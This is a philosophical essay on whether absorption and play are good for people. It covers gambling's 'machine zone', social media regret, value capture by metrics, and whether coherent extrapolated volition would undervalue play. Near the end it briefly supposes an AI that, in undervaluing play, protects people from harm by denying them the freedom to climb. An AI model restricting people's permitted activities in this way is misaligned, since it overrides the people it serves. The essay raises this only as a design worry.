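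The usual objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's "experience machine". Suppose a machine could give a violinist the experience of playing quartets superbly for the rest of her life, without her knowing she was plugged in. Nozick thought it would be a big mistake to plug in, because people want to do things and not just feel as if they are doing them. If he is right, her evening in the cellist's kitchen is good partly because she is really playing, which she would not be doing in the machine, however absorbed she was.

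Desire theorists can explain why she should stay in the kitchen, but they have to decide which desires count. Derek Parfit imagined a free, always available drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for another dose every morning. If well-being were the sum of satisfied desires, taking up the drug would make a person much better off. One solution is to give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict. But this gives authority to the kind of reflection that the argument gives us reason to distrust.

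Perfectionists, who are often classed as list theorists, think people do well by developing and exercising characteristic human capacities with excellence (*Prudential Perfectionism*). They can easily explain the value of climbing and chess, but find it harder to explain the value of an hour of Twister.

The legal philosopher John Finnis included play in his 1980 list of basic goods, alongside life, knowledge, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness and religion. He thought anyone could see the value of a performance done only for its own sake. In 2011 he redescribed this good as "excellence-in-performance, for its own sake", whether in work or in play. Tollefsen (2020), in *The Good of Play in John Finnis's Natural Law and Natural Rights*, argues that this still covers children's play, because even tea with an imaginary friend has rudimentary standards that a child can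 meet well. The game Twister is harder to fit under this description, because its best moment comes when everyone fails.

The philosophers Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas have a similar disagreement about games. In *Games and the Good*, both think that playing games can be good in itself. Hurka thinks this is mainly because games are difficult. Getting a ball into a hole is trivial, so any value must lie in the process. Tasioulas thinks the main good is play, not achievement. *Games and the Good Life* defends a view that includes both goods.

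The theories give different verdicts on some ordinary cases:

| Theory | A happy hour of Twister | A brilliant but joyless chess match | An hour of pleasant scrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Good | Not good at the time | Good |
| Desire theory | Good if the players want it | Good if she wants to play it | Good if it fits what the person wants overall |
| Perfectionism | Little value | Very good | Little value |
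| A list that includes play | Good | Good if she plays for its own sake | Good only if it counts as play or something else on the list |

Finnis's list directly supports the premise for play, but it doesn't mention absorption. Flow is good on most of these theories because it is enjoyable and usually takes skill. The premise is weakest for absorption alone, which need not involve pleasure, skill or play.

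### The machine zone

Mollie, a mother and hotel worker, ran through her pay cheques in two-day binges of video poker and cashed in her life insurance to keep playing. MIT News reports that she told the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, "I'm not playing to win." She wanted to stay in the "machine zone", where nothing else mattered. In *Addiction by Design*, which draws on fifteen years of field research in Las Vegas, Schüll describes a trance in which players' daily worries, social obligations and even awareness of their own bodies fade, and they play until they are exhausted or out of money.

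This is uncomfortably close to what climbers say about flow. Mollie attended to the game, forgot herself and didn't much care about the result. Her gambling was autotelic in at least one sense, since she played in order to keep playing. Yet she wasn't having a wonderful time, which suggests that absorption in something done for its own sake isn't always a great good.

Other gamblers describe a less peaceful experience. In *I want control and I imagine I have it*, a study of people with gambling problems in Sweden, participants spoke of being in a "bubble", but also of shouting at themselves and feeling torn between competing voices. Some of them evidently kept monitoring themselves but couldn't act on what they noticed.

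Dixon, Stange and colleagues (2017) studied the state in an experiment at an Ontario casino, reported in *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play*. They analysed data from 136 people who played slot machines at least once a month. Each made 250 spins on each of two games, using a simulator inside a real slot machine cabinet. Every spin cost 20 cents, and both games paid back 92.4 per cent of the money bet.

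In one game, players bet 20 cents on a single line of symbols. They lost 237 times and won 13 times, with long, dull stretches between wins. In the other game, they spread the 20 cents over 20 lines. They had 33 real wins, 168 plain losses and 49 "losses disguised as wins". In a disguised loss, a player might get back 15 of her 20 cents while the machine played the sounds and animations of a win. Players pressed the button for the next spin about as hard after a disguised loss as after a small win, and harder than after a plain loss. About three-quarters preferred the 20-line game.

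Dixon and colleagues call players' absorption in these games "dark flow". They measured it with five statements, such as "I lost track of time" and "I forgot everything around me". None concerned skill or challenge, so "dark absorption" would be a better name. In the 20-line game, people with more severe gambling problems reported more of it (a correlation of 0.57), as did people with more symptoms of depression (0.51). The researchers suspect that some depressed people gamble because it stops them brooding. Some gamblers had told them that playing was the only time they weren't thinking about the sadness in their lives.

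The link between flow and problem gambling may be weaker among ordinary players. Dixon and colleagues deliberately recruited many problem gamblers, which tends to make such a correlation larger. In *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect*, the correlation among 110 players was only about 0.20 for a multiline game. Players who reported more flow also tended to report more positive feeling (a correlation of 0.62), so the state is often pleasant while it lasts.

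Mollie's gambling is terrible mostly because of what it does to the rest of her life, not because of the zone itself. Suppose she could play for an hour after work on a machine that took no money, then go home. It is hard to see what would be wrong with this. A tired person who spends an hour on a jigsaw puzzle isn't doing anything obviously better.

Even so, the free machine doesn't show that absorption is good in itself. If the hour is good for her, that could be because she enjoys it or gets a rest from her worries. Without the pleasure and relief, there is little reason to think she is better off with her attention fixed on a screen than with her mind wandering. A weaker premise is more plausible: absorption is part of what makes many good activities good. That is still enough reason to worry about value targets that neglect absorption, but it means that counting people's absorbed hours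 can't measure how well they are doing.

### Lost in the feed

Many more people lose themselves in their phones than in slot machines, and with much less harm. Researchers have often attributed the appeal of social media to flow. *Flow on Social Media?* (Knierim, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 40 students in Germany. For five days, software on the students' phones logged their social media use, and three times a day the students listed any activities in which they had experienced flow. The questions didn't mention social media. Only 14 of the 673 reports (2.1 per cent) concerned social media.

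That figure gives little reason to think that flow is much rarer while scrolling than in the rest of the day. The students spent an average of 42 minutes a day on social media, including 28 minutes on apps used mostly for feeds and videos. Those 28 minutes are about 2.9 per cent of a 16-hour waking day. The comparison is crude because the reports counted episodes, not minutes.

Students also reported less flow when they used social media more than usual. Scrolling may have taken time from activities that bring flow, or students may have scrolled because they were too tired or low for anything demanding. Knierim and colleagues suggest that scrolling often produces "pseudo-flow", in which people are absorbed and lose track of time but have no clear goal and need little skill. The distinction is sensible, but they didn't measure challenge or skill during scrolling.

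Losing track of time doesn't reliably show that something has gone wrong. In *Losing Track of Time on TikTok?*, Jiang, Yan and Yang (2025) had 56 Chinese students watch short videos and read popular articles, spending either about 5 or about 16 minutes on each. The students' later estimates of how long they had spent did not differ noticeably between videos and reading. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest difference. It also can't show whether people find it harder to stop watching videos than to stop reading, because the researchers decided when everyone stopped.

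Forgetting isn't a reliable sign of whether absorption was good, either. In *Design Frictions on Social Media* (2024), only half of the 30 or so participants said they remembered most of what they saw on social media. But some of Høffding's musicians remembered nothing of their most intense performances and still thought them powerful.

People regret staying on social media longer than they meant to more than they regret long sessions in themselves. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, for a week. After each of 1,445 social media sessions, participants rated their regret from 1 to 7 and said whether they had spent more or less time than they intended. The gap between intended and actual time predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). When both were included in one model,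 the coefficient for the gap fell only slightly, to 0.72, while the coefficient for length halved to 0.18.

Participants answered both questions at the same time, so those who felt bad about a session may have been more inclined to say they had overrun. But the interviews suggest the same link. One participant opened her phone to relax before bed and found that two hours had passed. Another knew they were overrunning but "didn't do anything about it". Participants most often regretted sessions they had begun in order to avoid an unwanted task, and they knew from the start what they were doing. Self-monitoring didn't make them stop, though it presumably made the scrolling less pleasant.

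### When the score takes over

Unlike someone scrolling, who may have no goal, a person who posts pictures to collect likes has a very clear one. Nguyen's striving players take up a goal for an evening and then drop it, but Nguyen has also studied goals that people fail to drop. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a couple, John and Shelley, on a long European holiday with a friend. The couple wouldn't go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps, and they cancelled dinners because they hadn't reached their daily Fitbit targets. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

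He calls this "value capture". A person has rich or subtle values, or is still working out what she values. She encounters a simplified version of those values in her surroundings, often a number. That version then dominates her decisions in that area, and she doesn't adapt it to her own circumstances. Nguyen develops the idea for a wider audience in his book *The Score*, which Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) discusses.

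A person can use a number without being captured by it. Someone who wants to feel less stiff after long days at a laptop might decide to aim for more steps. If she stops after a few months to ask whether she feels better, and changes the target if she doesn't, she is still in charge. Capture can also be hard to notice. Nguyen describes an academic who would still say that he cares about truth and understanding, but who now judges whether an article has those qualities by how often others cite it.

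Games make people good at caring about simple goals, which is why designers of other products borrow points and rankings from them. Caring about a simple goal is safe in a board game because the game ends, but counting steps on a pedometer has no set end. A game designer can also choose a goal because the struggle for it will be fun, while the makers of a fitness tracker choose steps largely because a cheap device can count them. Nguyen points out that a Fitbit can't measure the calm of paddling across a lake.

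Absorption without a goal, such as listening to a thunderstorm, doesn't carry this risk because there is no score to keep caring about afterward. But value capture also happens outside play. Nguyen's main example is students who let a magazine's rankings decide which law school is best for them. It is a risk wherever people adopt goals that someone else has simplified, and play is unusual mainly because adopting such a goal is the point of playing.

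Capture can also spoil the absorption itself. Etkin's step-counters enjoyed their walks less, but they would have thought the walks a success if they had later judged them by the number of steps.

### Telling good absorption from bad

Judging absorption by the worth of its object undervalues absorption in jigsaw puzzles and in games, whose goals are usually trivial, though it rightly ranks attention to Haydn above attention to a slot machine. Defenders of this test could reply that the object is the whole activity rather than its goal, so a chess player is attending to a beautiful struggle. They would then have to say which activities are worthwhile, which is the question the test was supposed to answer.

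Skill is easier to observe, because an experimenter can check whether people improve with practice without asking them how they feel about their lives. The test separates climbing from slot machines, but the observer has to check whether an activity takes skill, not just whether participants think it does. *Short-term cognitive impacts of electronic gaming machines* reports that most participants in earlier studies thought these machines involved some skill, although the results were pure chance. The test also excludes good absorption that takes little skill, such as listening to a record. Skilled people can also come to depend on flow. Dixon and colleagues took the phrase "dark flow" from a study of dependence among big-wave surfers.

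Being free to stop seems closer to what Mollie lacked. Nguyen's *Mario Kart* player drops the controller when a friend texts in distress, while one of Schüll's gamblers wore dark, thick trousers so that she could urinate without leaving the machine. But people whose absorption is good don't always stop when they should either. A child building a dam doesn't hear her father calling, and a reader finishes a novel at three in the morning. A better test is whether a person can stop once she notices that she has reason to. The child comes when her father taps her on the shoulder, whereas some of the scrollers noticed that they had reason to stop and carried on.

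This version of the test is the most useful of the three, because it shows what is wrong in the worst cases without ruling out idle fun. It doesn't cover everything that makes absorption good, since someone who can easily stop playing a dull game may still waste her evening on it. Enforcing the test with a timer would be a mistake. Ahmed and colleagues' participants complained that timers count useful and wasted time alike, and one said that seeing a blocker made them scroll for longer than they would have if left to get bored.

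An alternative is to ask people afterwards whether they are glad they did it. This allows for differences between people, and it would count against much of Mollie's gambling. But the answer depends on when they are asked, since guilt about pleasure tends to fade and regret about missing it tends to grow. Value capture is a more serious problem. John and Shelley might come home delighted with their step counts, but if they now judge holidays by steps, their approval is itself a result of value capture.

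If reflective people undervalue absorption, a test based on their approval will repeat the mistake. The other tests avoid this only in part. An observer can measure skill, or see that a gambler stays at her machine during a fire alarm, without asking what she thinks of herself on reflection. But measuring whether people overrun, as Ahmed and colleagues did, requires a plan they made beforehand, and somebody has to decide that skill matters or that a fire alarm is a good reason to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about theories of well-being, all of which ultimately rest on reflective judgement.

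All the tests therefore require some reflection, but not necessarily the same kind. We can judge that Mollie should be able to leave the machine when her child needs her without asking what sort of person she would like to be. Such a judgement could be sound even if people are bad at judging the time they themselves spend absorbed.

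## Whether an idealized self would undervalue these goods

Coherent extrapolated volition depends on what sort of people we would like to be, but it would also correct our mistakes, including any we make about how much we enjoy climbing or painting. An AI that followed it might therefore give play more weight than we do now, because it would correct our beliefs, or less weight, because it would act on our ideals.

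### What the AI would work out

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knew this wouldn't simply hand over box A, because Fred wants the diamond. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what someone wants in this sense, as opposed to what they decide. Under CEV, an AI would model people's minds, predict how their wishes would change if those people improved in certain ways, and act where the resulting wishes strongly agreed.

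One improvement is that people would know more, which should lead them to value absorbing activities they now wrongly expect to dislike. If a man would love folk dancing but has never tried it, his volition might include dancing even though he turns down every invitation.

But knowledge spoils some kinds of play. A woman who already knew every answer wouldn't want to do the crossword, and thinking faster, another of Yudkowsky's improvements, could ruin chess in the same way. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author writing as crazy88 describe a similar problem: someone may want to look up film times, but a fully informed version of her wouldn't, because she would already know them. Several philosophers have solved this by asking what the informed version would advise the uninformed one to do. Someone who knew all the answers could still advise her ignorant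 self to spend Sunday morning on the crossword. So CEV can make room for puzzles and games, as long as the AI is guided by what the idealized self would want for the real person rather than for herself.

### The people we wished we were

The clause most likely to count against play is "were more the people we wished we were". In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve, saying that Steve is a danger to others when really Fred hates him. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the murder, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition. He calls what people are "human" and what they wish they were "humane", and he wants CEV to reflect both.

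Nobody will regret that the murder is left out, but an AI could reason in the same way about a man who loves computer games and wishes he didn't. Yudkowsky's AI would ask, "Does Fred want this desire included in his volition?" If the gamer's answer is no, his love of games might not count, however much he enjoys playing.

Correcting the gamer's beliefs about games might not change his answer. Yudkowsky supposes that Fred's wish to be free of hatred grows stronger even after he learns that celestial beings are a myth. Similarly, a man might learn contempt for games from a father who thought they led to ruin, find out that they don't, and still want to be rid of them.

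Yudkowsky wants a humane future to include fun. He lists laughter, naughtiness and "juvenile mischief" among the things he values, alongside compassion and serene wisdom. He rejects giving an AI a short list of moral principles, partly because people have hundreds of drives and any short list would omit most of them. Play could easily be among those omitted. But his AI would act on what people would wish for, not on his own list. He also suggests that when the AI predicts how people would influence one another as they grew up together, it might not search out "the most appealing trash-talk TV show", so some idle pleasures would apparently need a justification to be included.

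### When distant selves say no

Yudkowsky would limit how far the AI follows idealized selves. He uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person who supposedly has it. In his view, distance should weaken "do this" much faster than it weakens "don't do that". For example, if there is an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

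Whether this rule would protect present pastimes depends on what the distant selves think of them. If they treasure Twister, the rule would help keep the game from disappearing. If they think Twister is a waste of a life, the rule would discount their objection for distance less than it would have discounted their approval. Yudkowsky adds that the AI needs less agreement to rule out a narrow set of futures than to steer people into one, and banning a single game would rule out a very narrow set.

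Players would have some protection, because he doesn't settle disagreements by majority vote. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, and people who love a game usually feel more strongly about it than those who object to it.

We can't rely on the rule to protect present pastimes, though, because it is not a firm part of the proposal. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky says he has changed his mind and now thinks the rule might not belong in the AI's initial design. He worries that a design requiring so much agreement would be too hard to improve.

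### Ten hours of climbing or ten of study

CEV is very different from a target that takes people's self-assessments as they stand. Many surveys ask people to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10, and a government could aim to raise the average. One attraction of the question is that people can answer by whatever standards they like. But a climber who thinks a good life is full of qualifications would give a lower score for lacking them, even if she is wrong about how much she would enjoy getting them. The government would then be acting on her mistake, which CEV is meant to correct.

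Suppose she has ten free hours a week and can spend them either climbing or studying for an accountancy exam. The numbers here are invented. She scores each hour like this:

hourly score = w × enjoyment + lasting benefit

The weight w is how much she thinks her enjoyment should count, and it starts at 1. On Sunday evening, she predicts that her enjoyment will be 5 out of 10 for climbing and 4 for studying. She puts the lasting benefit of an hour at 1 for climbing and 3 for studying. Studying totals 7 and climbing totals 6, so she plans to study. But when her phone prompts her during the week, she rates her enjoyment at 8 while climbing and 3 while studying.

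| | Ten hours of climbing | Ten hours of study |
|---|---|---|
| Her plan on Sunday (w = 1) | 60 | 70 |
| With her beliefs corrected (w = 1) | 90 | 60 |
| Beliefs corrected, and she cares less about enjoyment (w = 0.25) | 30 | 37.5 |

Correcting her beliefs reverses the ranking. Woolley and Fishbach's experiments suggest that people make this kind of mistake when they plan. If CEV only corrected her beliefs, it would give her more climbing than a target that relied on her Sunday plan.

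In the last row, the AI has also made her more like the person she wishes she were, who cares only a quarter as much about enjoying herself. Studying now scores higher again, even though she has no false beliefs left. Climbing scores higher only if 8w + 1 is greater than 3w + 3, or w is above 0.4, so only a strong wish to care less about fun would change the result.

A wish to be more disciplined needn't lower w. If she wants to carry out her plans, discipline will get her to the crag on a cold Saturday when she would rather stay in bed. The wish counts against climbing only if she wants to change what she cares about. "I wish I were more disciplined" could mean either, so an AI would have to find out which.

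### What people say they want to be like

In 2014 the psychologists Nathan Hudson and Brent Roberts found that most of the people they surveyed wanted to become more conscientious, which includes being more self-disciplined, but most also wanted to become more outgoing and less anxious. Someone who became more conscientious might spend fewer evenings on board games, but becoming more sociable and relaxed might lead them to spend more, and to worry less about wasting time. Because these traits are broad, we can't infer from the answers whether people wish they were more playful or more easily absorbed. But the answers do make it unlikely that a typical person's ideal self is simply a harder worker.

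It is also unclear why an AI should idealize anyone's desires. The philosopher David Enoch compares idealizing them to putting a new battery in a watch. Replacing the battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if a person's desires determine what is good for her, there seems to be no independent truth for better desires to match, and so no reason to idealize them.

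Sobel (2009) answers in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that idealizing gives people an accurate idea of what their options would be like. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it, even though she would love it. Her good still depends on her desires, specifically the ones she would have if she knew what she was choosing.

This is a convincing defence of "knew more", and it suits absorption well, because on Sunday the climber misjudges what it is like to be on the rock. It doesn't defend "were more the people we wished we were", because becoming more disciplined doesn't teach her anything about climbing.

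There is a separate case for taking a person's ideals into account. The philosopher Connie Rosati objects that theories based on full information identify a person with her current motives, and so can't properly answer questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are part of her motives. They disagree about whether such theories can account for ideals, but both take ideals seriously. Ignoring ideals to protect play would mean ignoring an alcoholic's wish to stop wanting drink, which is an ideal of the same kind as the gamer's wish to stop wanting games. But the AI would need some way to tell these wishes apart, and the gamer may be just as sincere as the alcoholic.

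### Could a fully informed judge understand absorption?

Even if the AI only gives the climber information and leaves her character alone, she might still undervalue climbing, because a judge surveying many lives may be unable to grasp some aspect of absorption.

This worry draws on Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), published fifteen years before he defended idealization. He argued that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. A judge who remembered forty years as a monk could hardly experience a poker player's life as the poker player does. Sobel therefore considered a judge who lives each life in turn, with no memory of the others, and gets all the memories back at the end. He thought this would fail too, because suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of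 view may be nothing like living it, and the judge might even go mad.

Absorption makes this problem worse. While the climber is on the rock, the next hold matters to her more than anything else. A judge who remembers that hour among ten thousand lives may recall every sensation in the climber's fingers but no longer cares about the hold, just as players stop caring about Nguyen's green tokens when the game ends. Even perfect memory wouldn't bring back that caring, which was much of what made the hour good.

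Other goods lose less in this way. A judge who looks back on a friendship or a medical discovery can still see why it was worth having, because people value these from the outside as well as from within. So the judge's errors would tend to count against absorption and play, and would be worst for games with silly goals. This is the strongest version of the argument that reflection leads people to undervalue these goods, since it applies even to a judge who has no false beliefs, remembers well and has no wish to be more disciplined.

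Rosati goes further and doubts that such a judge could exist. *Review of "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good"* (Norlin, 1995) explains her argument that people need a certain character to appreciate certain lives. She argues that someone who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness would be so changeable that she would have no personality with which to prefer either. The same might be true of a judge who had to find Twister both hilarious and beneath her dignity.

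Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a judge is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply only if the judge has to know everything. A theory based on what someone would want if she knew all she was capable of knowing might survive them. This reply is a good defense of modest idealization, such as showing the climber her own ratings, but it gives less support to extrapolating as far as Yudkowsky does.

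The philosopher J. David Velleman raised a more practical difficulty. No real person could come to know everything without her mind changing a great deal, and different changes might leave her with different desires. If an AI informed the climber with vivid replays of her best days, she might want to climb more than if it used accident statistics. Whoever chose the method would then also be choosing how much play is worth.

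### Judging a life without living it

Yudkowsky answered Sobel's objections in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. He doubts that the best judge of a life is someone who has lived it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was wonderful, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him any. He would rather judge possible future experiences by his present values, including how much he now cares about his future selves getting what they want.

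This answers Sobel's claim that a judge has to live each life. It also matters for the suspicion about self-monitoring, because the AI predicts what the climber would conclude without interrupting her to think about it. In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky even says that CEV would probably harm people if it argued with them or showed them its reasoning. In this respect, CEV would disrupt absorption less than a survey that keeps asking people how satisfied they are.

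The heroin example is less helpful for judging how much absorption is worth. Like an addict's craving, the climber's passion for the next hold exists only while she is in a particular state. If the AI ignores the craving for that reason, it needs another reason not to ignore her passion. Her present values might supply one, since she likes being someone who climbs, but then the answer depends on whether those values give climbing the right weight. Yudkowsky concedes that his reply to Sobel mostly moves the difficulty to building the judge.

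Yudkowsky deals better with another of Sobel's worries, that an idealized self might find ordinary life so limited that she would think her real self better off dead. In the case of play, a mind that finds chess trivial might think a chess player's evenings worthless. He suspects that such verdicts come from judging everything as a gain or loss from one's own position. A judge with an accurate model of the chess player would see what those evenings were like for her, just as a father who gets nothing out of noughts and crosses can see that his five-year-old is having a wonderful time.

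*Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's argument by the writer Gwern, replies instead that the argument works only if the judge must never make a mistake. People compare experiences well enough without meeting that standard, so an idealized judge needn't meet it either. This is right about judging lives in general. But if the argument about absorption is right, the errors will mostly run in one direction, and allowing some error doesn't remove a bias. CEV could make such a bias harder to notice, because it acts where people's idealized wishes agree. If everyone's idealized self made the same mistake about games, the AI would find strong agreement.

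### Reflection that approves of its own absence

A judge could also value absorption because she knows that thinking about value interferes with it. Railton (1984) developed this idea for pleasure and morality in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*. His "sophisticated hedonist" wants the happiest life he can have but doesn't insist on thinking about happiness, and is willing to stop aiming at it whenever doing so would make him happier. He still keeps an eye on his life as a whole, and would change it if he thought another would be better for him.

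In one of Railton's examples, a very competitive tennis player learns that his obsession with winning is making him play worse. A professional tells him to devote himself to the game and think less about how he is doing. He does, and finds the absorption deeply satisfying. He also wins more, and he would have dropped the plan if he hadn't.

*The tennis players paradox* (2010), a blog post on Railton's argument, objects that the player has given up his original view. He at first cared only about winning, but had to admit that other goals mattered too. On this account, someone who follows a theory by no longer thinking in its terms has in practice rejected it.

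This objection is too quick, because the player still uses the old standard. If devotion to the game made him lose every match, he would notice and reconsider. In Nguyen's terms, he has a purpose in the background and a different goal on court. But the objection does show that the example is a weak defence of absorption. The player approves of being absorbed because it helps him win. If a pill would help him win more, then by his original standard he should take the pill and forget about loving the game. A person can approve of absorption on reflection and still value it only for its results.

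A hedonist has a better reason to value absorption, since much of his happiness consists of absorbed hours. Derek Parfit's example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is Kate, a writer who believes that only her own happiness is ultimately good for her, but who most wants to write the best books she can. She wants this so much that she sometimes works until she collapses and becomes depressed. She knows she would be happier if she worked a little less. But she also knows the work would bore her if she cared much less about her books, so she is glad to care as much as she does.

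Parfit called a theory "self-effacing" if it tells people to make themselves believe a different one. A theory can be self-effacing without being false, and Kate, in Parfit's example, doesn't even need to change her beliefs, only to act on other motives. A climber could reason the same way about wanting to reach the top. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks reflective people must approve of constant reflection.

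*The Alienation Objection*, an article on the website utilitarianism.net, describes another strategy, in which concern for particular goods is part of concern for what is good overall. A man who loves his friend thereby cares about one of the things that make the world better, so he doesn't need to put his theory out of mind. This works for a quartet player who loves the music, but less well for striving play, because the player has to care about winning, and winning at Twister doesn't make the world better.

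Play is still an easier case than friendship. Baker and Maguire, in *The Alienation Objection to Consequentialism*, call a theory alienating if accepting it keeps people from taking part properly in an ideal such as friendship or community. A friend might be hurt to learn that he was invited to dinner because of a theory of well-being. But a tennis opponent has no such complaint if the other player took up the game for the sake of his own happiness and is now trying his hardest to win.

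None of these replies determines how much absorption is worth. Kate approves of her devotion only because she already counts the happiness it brings. If the climber's idealized self gives enjoyment a weight of 0.25, that self can fully understand that monitoring spoils climbing and still prefer the exam.

### Utopias full of games

Some people who have thought hard about an ideal life have filled it with play. In Suits's *The Grasshopper*, machines supply everything people need, and even psychological troubles have been cured. Since nothing needs doing, anything people choose to do becomes a kind of game. A man who likes building houses can still build them, but only for the sake of building. Suits concludes that playing games is the ideal of existence.

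But the book ends with a worrying vision in which the people of this utopia come to think that a life of mere games isn't worth living, and start telling themselves that hand-built houses are better than machine-built ones. Suits therefore imagined both a philosopher who ranks play highest on reflection and a whole population who reject it on reflection.

In *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, Yorke (2019) thinks the argument fails on its own terms. Suits's utopia requires a culture in which people no longer do anything as a means to something they need. We can't now imagine such a culture, so we can't know what its games would be like and have no good reason to think that playing them would be ideal. Yorke would rather treat the utopia as an ideal to guide the design of better games. If we can't know what people in utopia would play, we can also learn little from their preferences about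 how much time a present-day climber should spend climbing.

Yudkowsky took up a related question in his Fun Theory posts, mostly from 2008 and 2009, which ask what would make an endless future worth living. He argued that we shouldn't always want life to be easier, just as we shouldn't always want a video game to be easier, and that games should be fun to play and not just fun to win. Yudkowsky, who also proposed CEV, therefore gives challenge a large place in his own idealized picture of human life. But he also puts a lot of weight on novelty and improvement, which favours learning to climb more than playing Twister for the hundredth time.

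Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a world in which machines do everything better than people can. He asks what could still make life good, and his answers include pleasure, activities done for their own sake, and purposes that people adopt artificially, as players do in a game. His view leaves more room for idle fun, because he thinks pleasure alone would be worth a great deal.

These three thinkers show that careful reflection doesn't have to neglect play. But all of them were already interested in games or challenge, so they aren't a representative sample of people. They also imagine a world where nobody has to work, so an afternoon of chess takes time only from other leisure. The climber, however, has an exam to pass. People can think that play would fill a perfect life and still give it too little time in their actual lives.

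### Reflective endorsement in AI design now

No company builds its AI to follow CEV, but designers do appeal to what people would endorse on reflection. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to try to maximise engagement or reliance. It says people can rely on Claude for some things, but that it matters whether they would endorse this on reflection. It also says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom we go back to because they add something to our lives.

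Research on recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see in a feed, suggests the same conclusion. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan argue that a person may have a long session because she has found something valuable or just because she can't resist the next item, and that the two can look the same in the platform's data. Smitha Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users did not prefer the political posts that the site's engagement-based algorithm chose for them. Designers who want people to be happy with their feeds on reflection could ask them what they want to see and rank posts accordingly.

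This would probably be an improvement for scrollers who regret their evenings, but it puts harmless fun at risk. A man who spends three hours in a text adventure with Claude might say the next morning that he should have gone to bed. Keinan and Kivetz's results suggest that he might judge the same evening more kindly in five years. If a designer trusts only what the man says that morning, the man will get fewer adventures than may be good for him. The constitution's wording doesn't require designers to do this, but it leaves open when and how a person reflects, so someone has to decide both.

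### Possible remedies

The most obvious remedy is to collect reports during activities and use them to correct people's expectations. In the example, this raised the climber's estimate of her enjoyment from 5 to 8. Designers could do it today, without any theory of idealized selves. The method must not ruin the enjoyment it measures, and Genc and colleagues' foot pedal suggests that this is possible in some activities. But the method can't determine how much enjoyment should count. It might also make a slot machine look good, since players who are more absorbed tend to report more positive feelings.

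An AI could go further and give the absorbed self a vote. Muehlhauser and crazy88 discuss a model, inspired by Bostrom, in which the AI simulates versions of a person from different times and with different histories, who form a parliament that votes and trades. A delegate who loved climbing but cared little about Tuesday evenings could give them up for study in return for Saturdays on the rock. A minority of playful selves could protect some time for play this way, even if most of the parliament admired hard work.

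It is hard to decide who should get a seat. If every absorbed state has a delegate, then so does the gambler in the machine zone, who will vote to keep playing. Muehlhauser and crazy88 similarly warn that choosing members at random could lead to "a vote by the mad" if most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane. They also admit that no member will have lived all the other members' lives, so each may misjudge the others' lives.

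It is also unclear how an absorbed person could vote. The climber isn't comparing her hour with anything while she climbs, and if the AI interrupts her to ask, she is no longer absorbed and can only judge the hour in retrospect, like the others. It would make more sense to treat her reports, and signs such as whether she wants to go on, as evidence that every delegate has to take into account. This gives up the idea that the absorbed self has separate authority, but it avoids attributing to her opinions about things she isn't considering, such as accountancy.

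Another remedy is to check ideals against experience before acting on them. An AI or a psychologist could show the climber her ratings for the month and ask whether she still wishes she cared less about enjoying herself. Some people would probably drop the wish once they saw what they would lose. Others would keep it, like Fred after he stopped believing in celestial beings, and it is then hard to say they are making a mistake rather than choosing a different life.

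It may be safest for the AI to decide less. Yudkowsky suggests that CEV should set a few background rules that people can understand, rather than optimise every detail of their lives. According to LessWrong's summary of CEV, he also wants the AI to keep options open where people's extrapolated wishes could lead to more than one outcome. Under such rules, it wouldn't matter much if the AI's model of the climber undervalued her enjoyment, because she would still decide how to spend her ten hours.

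Undervaluing these goods would affect the rules themselves. Yudkowsky warns of a future like the one in the story *With Folded Hands*, where robots protect people from all harm with no regard for their liberty. An AI that undervalued climbing might see no reason to let anyone climb a cliff. People who are left free can still make bad plans. The climber may spend Saturday at her desk, but she can realize by Sunday that this was a mistake and go climbing the next week.
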